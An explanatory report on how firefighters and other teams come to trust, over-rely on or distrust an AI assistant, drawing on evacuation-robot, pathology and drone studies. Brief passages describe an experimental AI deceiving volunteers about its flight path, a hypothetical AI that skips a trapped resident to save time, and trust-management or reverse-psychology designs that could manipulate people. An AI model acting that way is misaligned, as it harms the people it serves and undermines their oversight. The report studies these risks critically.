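Trust in the AI can spread without anyone mentioning it. If the leader sends searchers straight past a room that the AI has reported clear, they may assume he has a reason to believe the report, and he may take their silence as agreement. Everyone would then be relying on the AI's report while thinking that someone else had checked it. The leader can prevent this by naming his source, for instance "Skipping room two on the AI's report," which invites anyone who has looked inside to correct him.

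### After a mistake

Researchers have tested whether machines can win back trust in the ways people do, by apologising, explaining, promising to do better or denying fault. Kalluri cites Esterwood and Robert (2023), who found that none of these fully restored people's view of a robot's trustworthiness after it had let them down three times. In further work, the same pair found that apologies worked better on people who thought robots could feel emotion, and explanations worked better on people who thought robots acted intentionally. An apology from the AI may therefore do little to restore the trust of firefighters who see it as equipment.

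An apology that sounds human may backfire. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes an experiment in which being open about a failure helped to repair trust, but people judged a very human-like AI that admitted mistakes to be less competent than a more machine-like one. Timing also seems to matter. Kalluri, Tower and Brooks (2024) found that a robot that acknowledged a failure before anyone raised it kept 41 per cent more trust than one that explained itself afterwards. If timing does matter, the search team's AI should withdraw a wrong report as soon as it detects the error, even if nobody has noticed.

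During the search, a short correction is enough, and an apology would only delay the next call. The explanation can wait for the debriefing, when the crew can replay the camera footage and see that smoke hid the bed. Unlike an apology alone, this lets them trust the AI less in smoke while still trusting its radio log, which the smoke didn't affect.

A crew has reason to believe a promise that the mistake won't happen again only if the developers have changed the software and tested the change. If the AI still misses one person in ten, the crew's trust should not return to what it was before they found out. Trust repair can go too far. In Kalluri's simulation, the least reliable robot ended up with the highest trust score of any scenario, although its teams completed only 33.4 per cent of their tasks. The simulated robots and people followed rules that Kalluri wrote, so the result doesn't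 predict what a real crew would do, but it does show that restored trust is a poor goal in itself.

Mistakes of judgment may damage trust differently from mistakes of perception. An AI that overlooks a trapped resident has failed at its job, but if it sees the resident and sends the crew past to save time, the crew may doubt its purpose. Evidence conflicts on how well trust recovers from such violations. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, trust in an AI that had acted unethically returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes other research in which trust stayed low even as people gained experience with the AI, and concludes that changed behaviour repairs trust better than words. Fire services should plan for the slower recovery, because a crew that distrusts the AI's priorities has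 reason to question even its accurate reports.

Results from games may also make recovery look easier than it is. The review mentions a game in which people and an AI often misunderstood each other, yet the players stayed calm and accepted that both sides made mistakes. They could do so because a misunderstanding did little harm. A firefighter who nearly left a child behind because of the AI may not be so forgiving, even after 30 or 300 correct reports.

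### Willingness to be heard and recorded

People need to trust how their words will be handled as well as the AI's accuracy, because the service may keep recordings of what the AI hears and sees. A searcher who believes the AI's reports completely may still not want it to hear him admit that he skipped a room.

Emergency services already record much of their radio traffic, but finding one remark in hundreds of hours of audio is slow. An AI that transcribes every call and labels it with the speaker's name makes the recordings searchable. A supervisor could then look up every time a particular firefighter asked for an order to be repeated. The firefighter may reasonably think the safety aid has become a way to check up on him, even if nobody has used it that way yet.

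Soldiers could face even closer monitoring. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that the US Air Force is working with Neurable, which makes headphones fitted with electrodes, to study whether the headphones can track service members' cognitive fitness. Some scientists worry that AI's ability to monitor a soldier's mental state, or what he sees, may advance faster than safeguards against misuse of the data. A soldier might accept an AI that listens for gunfire but object to one that also records how tired he is, particularly if the record could affect his next posting.

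People who expect recordings to be used against them may talk off the channel, by lifting a mask to speak face to face or by using a personal phone. The AI is then likely to miss the remarks it most needs. Suppose a crew makes 100 useful remarks during a search, and ten of them admit a doubt or a mistake. If five of those ten are made off the channel, the AI still hears 95 of the 100 remarks but misses half of those that would have corrected its understanding of the search.

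For example, a searcher may tell only his partner that he didn't reach the back bedroom. The AI heard him enter the flat and come out, so it lists the flat as searched. The leader in the corridor, who would have heard the admission if it had been made on the radio, has no reason to doubt the list. If the crew later discovers the gap, they will probably blame the AI and trust it less, although it never had the information. Under the formula above, this counts as one more failure.

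Deleting every recording immediately would remove the fear, but developers need recordings to retrain speech models on local radio, and crews need them to find out why the AI made a mistake. A service could keep recordings for these purposes and bar supervisors from using them in routine discipline. It can't promise that a court will never ask for them, and it would lose the crew's confidence if it pretended otherwise. With written rules on who may listen, for what purpose and for how long, people would at least know what they are agreeing to.

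Such rules matter only if people believe them, and one disciplinary case built on a recording could undo years of assurances. Recording raises similar questions for pilots, surgical teams and police officers, so a fire service should study their experience before writing its own rules. It can also monitor its own channel. If firefighters mostly stop reporting skipped rooms and second thoughts over the radio once the AI arrives, they have most likely started saying these things somewhere else.

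## How does stress change a team's reliance on the AI?

Stress can change how much a team relies on the AI without changing how much they trust it. For example, a crew that learned in training to search smoky bedrooms by hand, whatever the AI reports, may stop doing so in a real fire.

"Stress" covers several conditions that affect people differently. Here is what each would probably do to a firefighter on the search team:

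| Source of stress | Attention | Memory | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | He looks at fewer things before he acts | He has no time to recall how the AI did earlier | Even a ten-second look into a room seems expensive |
| Workload | The radio, his partner and the hose compete for it | New messages push out older ones | The check waits behind other tasks and may never happen |
| Physical danger | It narrows to the threat and the most obvious way out | Practised routines come to mind more easily than recent instructions | He may not notice that there is an alternative to check |
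| Fatigue | It drifts, and he notices changes late | Recent mistakes make less impression on him | He may skip checks, or do more of them to compensate |
| Noise | Hearing a message at all takes effort | He can't recall words that he never heard | Asking for a repeat takes air time, and the repeat may be no clearer |

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* (Ferguson) describes a laboratory experiment at Washington State University which suggests that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. A tired searcher might therefore keep treating the AI's reports as before, even after hearing that it has missed someone. However, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, who studied tired people working with automation in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (2011), had observed in earlier work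 that tired operators tended to compensate by gathering more information.

A heavy workload doesn't necessarily make people welcome help either. The review *Dealing with information overload* describes a study in which people judged written scenarios about decision aids. It reports that more autonomous aids reduced the information load under some conditions, but people were less inclined to use them. Reading about a heavy workload is very different from having one, though, and a leader with three people calling at once may be more willing to accept such an aid.

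### Lean on the AI or drop it?

Checking takes time and attention, so one prediction is that people under stress will check less and rely on the AI more. At the extreme, this becomes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone acts on a machine's false message, and an error of omission when someone relies on the machine's silence and misses a danger it gave no warning of.

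The opposite prediction is that people under stress will drop the AI and return to habit and human voices. Some evidence from real emergencies supports this. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that people sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and leave by a more familiar door. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) reports that evacuees tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm and orderly way. A firefighter might similarly fall back on the search pattern he has practised for years and follow his crew.

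Both predictions could be right about different messages, so a team could become more credulous about some and more dismissive of others within the same few minutes. A hurried searcher has a reason to believe "Room two is clear" because it saves him work. If the AI tells him "Turn back and search room two again", he may find reasons to doubt it because it gives him more to do.

### Advice against the clock

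Some of the best evidence from trained professionals comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit.

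The researchers measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI's answer:

Reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |AI − final|)

A score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that the expert adopted its answer completely. The average was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one, a small but statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). If an expert first estimated 20 per cent and the AI estimated 40, a score of 0.48 would give a final answer of 29.6 per cent and a score of 0.54 would give 30.8, a difference of about one percentage point.

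In about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone ended up agreeing with a mistaken AI on the wrong side of an important medical threshold. These reversals were no more common under the time limit, but their errors were larger. Experts may judge the same image differently two weeks apart, so some of the reversals could have occurred without the AI. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate and offset some of the harm the time limit did when they worked alone.

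Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This is a reason to expect veteran firefighters to be less easily influenced by an AI than the students who take part in most experiments.

Earlier studies of time pressure disagree, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes research from 2009 in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable automated aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and did as well as it would have, or better. Relying on an aid under time pressure can therefore be sensible, provided the aid remains as reliable as it was before.

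*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* found no such benefit. In two laboratory experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, and those with an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. On the search team, the AI could likewise wait for a searcher to report what he sees in a room before saying what it sees through his camera, unless it has seen an immediate danger.

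People may also consult a machine more often without checking it less. In a study by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation significantly more often when time grew short, but their problem-solving strategies didn't change significantly. In the simulated drone missions described earlier, failures likewise led volunteers to tell the supposed AI more while trusting it less.

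Some research with current AI tools assumes that time pressure increases reliance on them. In *Offloading Score* (2026), 40 people built web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four. The paper calls the evidence that time pressure has this effect "robust" and treats higher scores in the one-hour group as a sign that its new measure of reliance works, so those scores aren't independent evidence of the effect.

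High stakes are a separate source of stress. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. The effect was medium-sized, but the study reports it only as a trend. People who took longer to decide were more likely to keep their own correct answers, but also more likely to reject correct advice. Giving leaders more time might therefore make them rely less on the AI without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

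### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the most often cited experiment on trust in emergencies. A physical robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, led 42 volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. Most of the volunteers were students.

For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. While each volunteer read an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off the alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit the volunteer had used to come in.

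In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) counts all 42 volunteers, including those from smaller follow-up trials. Of the 29 who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had seen no failure. R&D World quotes Robinette giving slightly different figures, with three people rather than two leaving by the marked exit.

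These groups are too small to show whether the failure made any difference. If people follow a faultless robot only 93 per cent of the time, there is about a two-in-five chance that 13 out of 13 will follow it. But the result counts against the prediction that people in an emergency return to habit, because nearly everyone gave up the familiar way out.

The experiment is weaker evidence that stress caused this behavior. Everyone faced the alarm, so there was no calm group for comparison, and people defer to robots in calm conditions too. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Of the 15 people who thought it might be a bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway.

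Participants' comments raise further doubts. Some dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. If they didn't know they had a choice, their opinion of the robot hardly affected where they went. A searcher who hears only "use stairwell one" could likewise follow the instruction because he knows of no other route, even if he has little faith in the AI.

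The same researchers had found the opposite in online experiments, where people had to get through a virtual maze. At first, people were about 15 per cent less likely to follow a robot when escaping an imaginary fire than when racing for a cash bonus. After the robot failed once, the number who chose to follow it fell by 50 per cent in the emergency and 30 per cent in the race.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling actual danger might explain the difference, perhaps because people in danger shift responsibility to the robot. But participants in the physical experiment also had a brightly lit robot with moving arms directly in front of them, which is harder to ignore than a figure on a screen, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fear from that of the robot's physical presence.

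Later experiments have reproduced the main result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study of 112 people, some alone and some in groups. About 95 per cent followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found that people's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in both.

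Another objection is that participants follow a robot because they think the experimenter wants them to. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual gunman attack to address this in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Before the attack, the robot encourages people to wander off, tells them they can use any exit, and gets lost twice to show that it is fallible. In one version, it switches off when the shooting starts so the researchers can see what people do without its advice.

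People also deferred strongly to robots in other work from Holbrook's laboratory. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds about a simulated life-or-death decision, although its advice was random and the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. According to UC Merced, more than half of the participants in a separate simulation delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

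Most of these people had no colleagues to listen to, and a search team does. A virtual experiment in Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, comes closer to the team's situation. It varied whether the robot had made a mistake and whether a crowd ran the other way:

| What participants had seen | Share who followed a robot that led them to the exit |
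|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | Under 12% |

The robot's result fell by 15 percentage points with the mistake alone, by 30 with the crowd alone, and by more than 60 with both. People seem to have excused the mistake until others gave them a reason to take it seriously. On a shared channel, one searcher who says "that's wrong, I can see the bed" might have a similar effect, especially if the crew already doubts the AI. If nobody speaks up, each member may excuse the AI's mistake, as volunteers alone in the hallway seem to have done with the robot's.

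The participants in the virtual experiment were in no danger, so the exact percentages may not apply in a real fire. Returning to human instructions isn't always safe either. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public announcements told people to go back to their desks.

### More errors and fewer checks

For the search team, the central danger is that the conditions that discourage checking also make the AI worse. The following figures are illustrative. In calm conditions, the AI errs in 5 per cent of its messages and the team checks 60 per cent of them. In noise and danger, it errs in 25 per cent and the team checks 20 per cent. Assume that every check catches the error, that the team acts on everything it doesn't check, and that errors are as common in the messages it checks as in the rest. Then:

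Errors acted on = error rate × share of messages not checked

Calm: 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2 per cent of all messages

Noise and danger: 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, or 20 per cent

The AI has become five times as likely to be wrong, but the team is ten times as likely to act on an error. The other combinations show how much each change contributes:

| | Team checks 60% | Team checks 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 5% of messages | 2% | 4% |
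| AI errs in 25% of messages | 10% | 20% |

Researchers disagree about how much stress reduces checking, and the pathologists' reliance on the AI rose only slightly under a time limit. But even if the firefighters check as often as before, the share of messages that are wrong and acted on still rises from 2 to 10 per cent, because the AI makes more errors. To keep that share at 2 per cent, the team would have to check 92 per cent of messages when it has the least time to check them.

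If the team instead stops relying on the AI and acts only on messages it has checked, it avoids these errors but also ignores correct messages. In noise and danger, the team leaves 80 of every 100 messages unchecked, of which 60 are right and 20 are wrong. A team that relied on the AI would act on all 80.

Whether it is worse to ignore the AI's messages or to follow them depends on what the messages are about. A team that ignores accurate reports that rooms are clear loses time searching them, but someone could be left behind if the team believes a false report. With warnings of weak floors, ignoring a true one could kill a searcher, and the team only has to take a detour if it follows a false one. Under stress, it would be safer to believe the AI's warnings than its reassurances, although people in a hurry may be tempted to do the opposite.

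The 20 per cent figure also depends on which messages searchers check. If they save their few checks for messages that sound doubtful, and those messages contain half of the errors, the share acted on falls to 12.5 per cent. This won't help with fluent errors, which don't sound doubtful. Checks also fail sometimes, since smoke that hides a child from the camera can hide the child from the searcher too.

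### Were the participants really stressed?

Ethics boards don't let researchers put people in mortal danger, so the experiments use clocks, artificial smoke and virtual gunmen. Wagner points out that the fight-or-flight response occurs only when people believe they may be in danger. Participants know they are in an experiment, and word that the emergency is fake can spread quickly at a university. He calls his laboratory's attempts to confirm simulation results with physical experiments "mixed".

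The close match between results in virtual reality and in a physical evacuation suggests that a virtual evacuation can stand in for a staged physical one. It doesn't show how people respond to real danger, because participants in both settings had good reason to expect that they would be safe.

Physiological measurements can show whether people's bodies reacted, which is better evidence than asking them later if they were frightened. Holbrook and colleagues built their simulation to record pupil size and grip strength. They want to learn whether aroused people follow the robot more, or miss exit signs because of "tunnel vision", but their description of the method gives no results. Pupils also widen in dim light, and anyone's heart beats faster after running up the stairs, so researchers need to compare stressed people with a calm group doing the same thing in the same light.

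The clearest figures come from driving. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a review, pools earlier experiments to measure how strongly stressful conditions affected drivers' bodies. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations when people drove themselves, but only 0.09 when the car drove itself, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Only three studies covered automated driving, so the apparent difference may be due to chance. If it is real, an event that would alarm people doing a task themselves may not alarm people watching a machine do it. An experimenter who sounds a siren while volunteers watch an automated system therefore can't assume that the volunteers are stressed.

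People in real emergencies may also do nothing, a response these experiments don't capture well. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Someone who does nothing is neither relying on a warning system nor choosing a human voice over it, so neither prediction applies.

Training also changes what people find stressful. Artificial smoke in a hallway may unsettle a student but barely affect a firefighter who has crawled through far worse. A change in the smoke that the student wouldn't notice might alarm the firefighter, and he might then start doubting the AI because it hasn't mentioned the change.

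## What brings reliance into line with the AI's real ability?

A firefighter who begins to doubt the AI in the middle of a fire can't stop to check whether he is right. Most methods of improving a team's reliance are therefore used before the mission, through documents, practice and agreed rules, although some researchers want the AI to adjust people's trust during the mission. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the goal as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, which for the search team will sometimes mean relying on the AI less.

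### Familiarization

The simplest method is to tell people how the AI works before they use it, or to let them practise with it. Someone who knows what the AI does well can give it those jobs and keep the others. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 60 students and staff from a university, nearly all of them experienced video-game players.

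Each participant flew a surveillance aircraft in a simple computer game, while a real AI that followed fixed rules flew another. In each four-minute round, they had to identify targets. They could earn extra points by identifying the weapons of hostile targets, which meant flying within range. The AI's aircraft took less damage than the participant's, so it made sense to send the AI to identify the weapons.

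Twenty participants read a six-page document on how the AI chose its route and on its strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 played a practice round with it. The rest learned only how to give it commands. The first two groups were more willing to send the AI after the weapons, especially in the first two of the four rounds. The third group gradually learned to do this on its own, and all three groups had almost the same average score (1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither).

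On a three-question quiz about what the AI would do next, the familiarized groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the others 1.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Bowers and colleagues also gave a trust questionnaire but don't report how the groups compared on it. So their experiment shows that familiarization changed how people used the AI at first, but not whether it changed their trust.

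A two-round head start made little difference in a game where anyone could experiment safely, but it might matter far more to a fire crew, who shouldn't have to learn during their first two fires that the AI misses people in smoke.

Each approach also had drawbacks. Eight of the 20 readers needed a round or two before they could use the document, and most participants found its formulas too complicated to help during play. Readers also tended to have the AI take all the risks and stick with that plan, which protected their own aircraft but ruled out the highest scores. Participants who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own targets, but they understood less about how it worked and reported more effort and frustration.

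Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free experimentation. For the search team, the document could be one page giving the AI's success rate at finding people in clear air and in smoke. The crew could then spend an afternoon with the AI in a smoke-filled training building, hiding dummies behind beds to see which ones it misses. None of this takes up air time during a search, though the crew would need a new page and more practice after each major software update.

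Experience with other AI may not substitute for familiarization with this one. Among the familiarized participants, those who knew about AI did worse on the quiz than those who didn't (1.45 correct answers compared with 2.11), perhaps because they assumed that this AI worked like others they knew. The trend was weak, but a fire service shouldn't assume that people who are keen on chatbots already understand the radio AI.

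### Training for the AI's failures

A person can know that the AI will fail without knowing what to do when it does. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested two kinds of training for this. Their data appear to come from the same drone sessions that Bhatti and colleagues analysed, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence. In those sessions, 30 pairs of volunteers worked with a hidden experimenter who played the AI pilot.

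Ten pairs received "calibration training", which aimed to give them realistic expectations of the AI. They read on slides that it was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. During the practice mission, the AI was slow to respond, and a researcher told them that it might be malfunctioning and that they should send their message again.

Another ten pairs received "coordination training". In their practice mission, the supposed AI waited only 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before it passed on information or asked for what was missing. Johnson and colleagues expected the volunteers to pick up the habit of sharing information early. The last ten pairs had ordinary training. All 30 then flew missions in which both the AI and the equipment failed:

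| Result | Calibration training | Coordination training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | Higher than in both other groups | Similar to ordinary training |
| Overcoming the AI's failures | No better than ordinary training | Better than ordinary training |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | No clear difference | Better than ordinary training |

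Johnson and colleagues interpret the calibration group's steady trust as a sign that these volunteers had expected failures and so didn't lose trust when they happened. But by the end, the supposed AI had repeatedly misunderstood the volunteers and deceived them about where it was flying, so their trust may have been too high. The groups' answers to a longer questionnaire about the AI's ability, integrity and goodwill did not differ significantly.

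The coordination group trusted the AI less than the calibration group did, yet it was the only group that handled the AI's failures better than the pairs with ordinary training. This fits the argument in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to influence people's trust in machines, that designers should calibrate what people do rather than the trust they report. The survey cites a study in which feedback on performance raised reported trust without a matching change in behaviour. A fire service that trained its crews until they reported the right level of trust might find them no better prepared for the AI's failures.

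However, the experiment made it hard for calibration training to show a benefit. Only the supposed AI could fly the drone, so the volunteers had to keep working with it or give up. Knowing when to distrust an AI is most useful to someone with an alternative, such as a leader who can send a searcher to look. The study also had only ten pairs in each group, so it could have missed moderate benefits, and none of the volunteers was in danger.

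Both kinds of training took the same time as the ordinary kind, with 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Coordination training teaches the habit of offering information before being asked, which could take up air time on a radio. The volunteers used text chat, which has room for any number of messages. On the radio, telling the leader "stairwell two still open" saves time if he was about to ask, since one message replaces a question and an answer, but it delays someone else's call if he didn't need to know.

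### Disclosing strengths and weaknesses

An AI can also show people how reliable it is while they work. A general figure, such as "right 80 per cent of the time", doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt, so an indication of how reliable each answer is should be more useful.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people recruited online. The participants used census details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. A real AI that was right 80 per cent of the time helped most of them. The worst outcome for a participant was a smaller bonus.

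| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 40 judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The improvement was small. Someone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 80 per cent, and even the best group got only one more answer right out of 40.

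The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that its confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. People who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors than people who saw only its answers, but more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. Disclosure brought people's reliance into line with the information they were shown, which helps only as far as that information is correct.

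The figures for similar people came from a second, simpler model that Behzad and colleagues trained to predict the first model's mistakes. Its predictions were right only 66 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the figures calibrated trust slightly better than confidence scores did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In this experiment, disclosure changed what participants did, but their opinions of the AI, including how much they said they trusted it, didn't differ significantly between the groups. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, calibration training changed what people said about the AI without improving how they coped with it.

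The participants were also told after every judgment whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. The search team gets no such feedback, so it would have to learn this in training, where instructors know who is in each room.

The leader can read a caveat on a display at a glance. The symbol for a room could change from a solid outline to a dotted one if smoke had obscured the camera. Over the radio, a two-second caveat on each of 20 reports would take 40 seconds. The AI could instead announce once, in about three seconds, "Smoke on second floor, I may miss people," and then update that warning only when the situation changed. The leader would need to include the warning when briefing anyone who joined the channel later.

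### Checks built into procedure

All of these methods are meant to improve people's judgment about when to check the AI. With a fixed rule, people don't have to make that decision, which is attractive because their judgment is likely to suffer in a fire.

Other professions already use such rules. Pilots read clearances back to air traffic controllers, and surgical teams pause to confirm the patient and the operation before the first cut. These examples make it plausible that a fire crew could follow similar rules, but they don't show how often the rules would catch an AI's errors, or how often people in danger would skip them. None of the experiments on familiarization, training or disclosure tested such a rule, so the case for using them with an AI on a fire channel rests mainly on reasoning.

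Reading a message back confirms only that someone heard it. If the AI announces "Room two clear" and the leader repeats it, both can be wrong. Reading back works better when the AI does it to check what it heard. When a searcher at the wardrobe says "nothing in here", the AI could ask, "Room two searched?" and he could answer, "No, wardrobe only." The exchange takes about four seconds and stops the misunderstanding before it reaches the leader.

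If the AI asked about 40 remarks in a 15-minute search, it would use 18 per cent of the air time, compared with about 4 per cent if it asked only about the ten that would change a room's status.

A second rule could require another source before anyone does something irreversible, such as leaving a floor for the last time. The source has to be independent, so a colleague who is repeating the AI's announcement doesn't count. Independence is also a matter of degree. Suppose that in smoke the AI overlooks 25 per cent of casualties and a searcher overlooks 10 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, both will overlook the same person in

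0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent of cases.

But a child behind a bed is hard for both of them to find. If the searcher misses 30 per cent of the casualties that the AI has missed, the figure rises to

0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, or 7.5 per cent.

The second source helps less than it first appeared to, but it still prevents more than two-thirds of the AI's misses. The luggage X-ray experiments suggest it will probably help more if the searcher looks before hearing the AI's opinion.

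Finally, the team can name tasks for which the AI's report is never enough on its own. Marking a room as searched should be one. The service could reserve the word "clear" for people and have the AI say "no one seen" instead, so that everyone on the channel knows whether a person or the AI made the report. The software could also keep a room on the leader's list until a named searcher confirms it has been searched, because a busy leader may forget a rule that exists only in a manual.

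This takes more than a few seconds of air time, since someone has to enter every room. If each room takes a minute to search, one pair of searchers needs ten minutes for ten rooms, however good the AI is. The AI can still save time by suggesting the order, beginning with rooms where it has seen someone. A false suggestion would then delay a search but not cancel it. Warnings of immediate danger should need no second source, since a false one usually causes only a detour.

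Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams working with robots agree on a "concept of operations" before a mission. It would set out what a robot may do alone, when it must hand a decision to a person and when it must signal uncertainty. For example, people would closely control an unreliable drone near civilians, but a slow robot mapping an empty building could work by itself. Webb and Hunt have not yet tested the idea, and they acknowledge that a team formed in an emergency would have little time to write such a document. They suggest that emergency services might standardize their approach.

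### AI that adjusts people's trust

Webb and Hunt's rules belong to a larger proposal called "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task rather than as high as possible. During a mission, robots would estimate how much each person trusts them. If trust was too low, a robot might explain itself or try to repair trust. If trust was too high, it could warn people about its limits, which Webb and Hunt call "trust dampening". People could also take over part of the task so that the task required less trust.

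Reducing the need for trust looks like the most useful of these for the search team, because nobody would have to adjust their opinion of the AI during a search. When smoke fills the upper floor, the AI could stop reporting whether rooms are occupied and show the leader only its camera pictures.

The other actions depend on estimating trust correctly, which is difficult. Webb and Hunt want to infer it from behaviour, bodily signals and communication patterns. They cite their group's experiment in which 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in a simulated emergency. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Nobody was in real danger, and this measure can't be applied to an AI that exists only on the radio, because it has no movements to match.

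Webb and Hunt also suggest that quick decisions and few interventions may indicate trust. Under stress, though, they may only mean that people have no time to check. An AI that treated haste as trust could start warning a crew about its own limits when they most needed the channel clear.

*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, still only a concept, aimed at swift trust. Wearable sensors would record signals from the heart, brain and eyes, from which software would estimate the wearer's workload, stress and mood. The software would combine these estimates with the AI's recent performance to grade the person's trust as low, medium or high, and adapt the timing, length and detail of the AI's explanations accordingly.

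Parts of it would suit a radio channel, such as limiting explanations to two or three seconds when people are overloaded. However, under one suggested rule, high workload or negative mood is enough to infer low trust. A firefighter who has just carried a casualty downstairs would probably meet that rule's conditions whatever he thought of the AI.

A more serious problem is that Fernando and colleagues want the explanations to increase trust over time. When the AI performs badly, they suggest corrective, fallback or "reassuring" explanations to win trust back. A correction or a fallback plan would help the search team, but reassurance would not, because trust in a failing AI should fall.

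Another reason not to aim for maximum trust is that it might not improve the team's performance. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi, and Yang, 2021) cites this finding from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a robot planned around its human partner's trust.

The shared channel adds a difficulty that these proposals don't resolve. If two searchers trust the AI too much and two trust it too little, a message that reassures the doubters will also reach the people who over-rely on it. The AI could speak to each person privately, but then each would have a different impression of how reliable it is.

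### Is managing trust a form of manipulation?

An AI that estimates people's trust and acts to change it may manipulate them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes manipulation as exploiting people's biases in ways likely to degrade their decisions, and holds that manipulation can be wrong even when it does no harm, because it fails to respect people's autonomy. By this standard, a voice designed to exploit a frightened searcher's deference to calm authority would be objectionable even if its advice was good.

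Guo and colleagues use a simulation to show how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. A robot scans buildings for threats and advises a simulated person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, which rises and falls with the robot's record much as in the counting model described earlier. Guo and colleagues tried two versions, one in which a person who doesn't follow the advice uses their own judgment and one in which they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

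Suppose that trust has fallen to 0.2 and the robot has found a threat, so it wants the person to wear the gear. Suppose also that the person, left to their own judgment, would wear it half the time. The chance that they wear it is then:

| The robot's advice | A person who otherwise uses their own judgment | A person who otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% | 20% |
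| Don't wear it | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | 80% |

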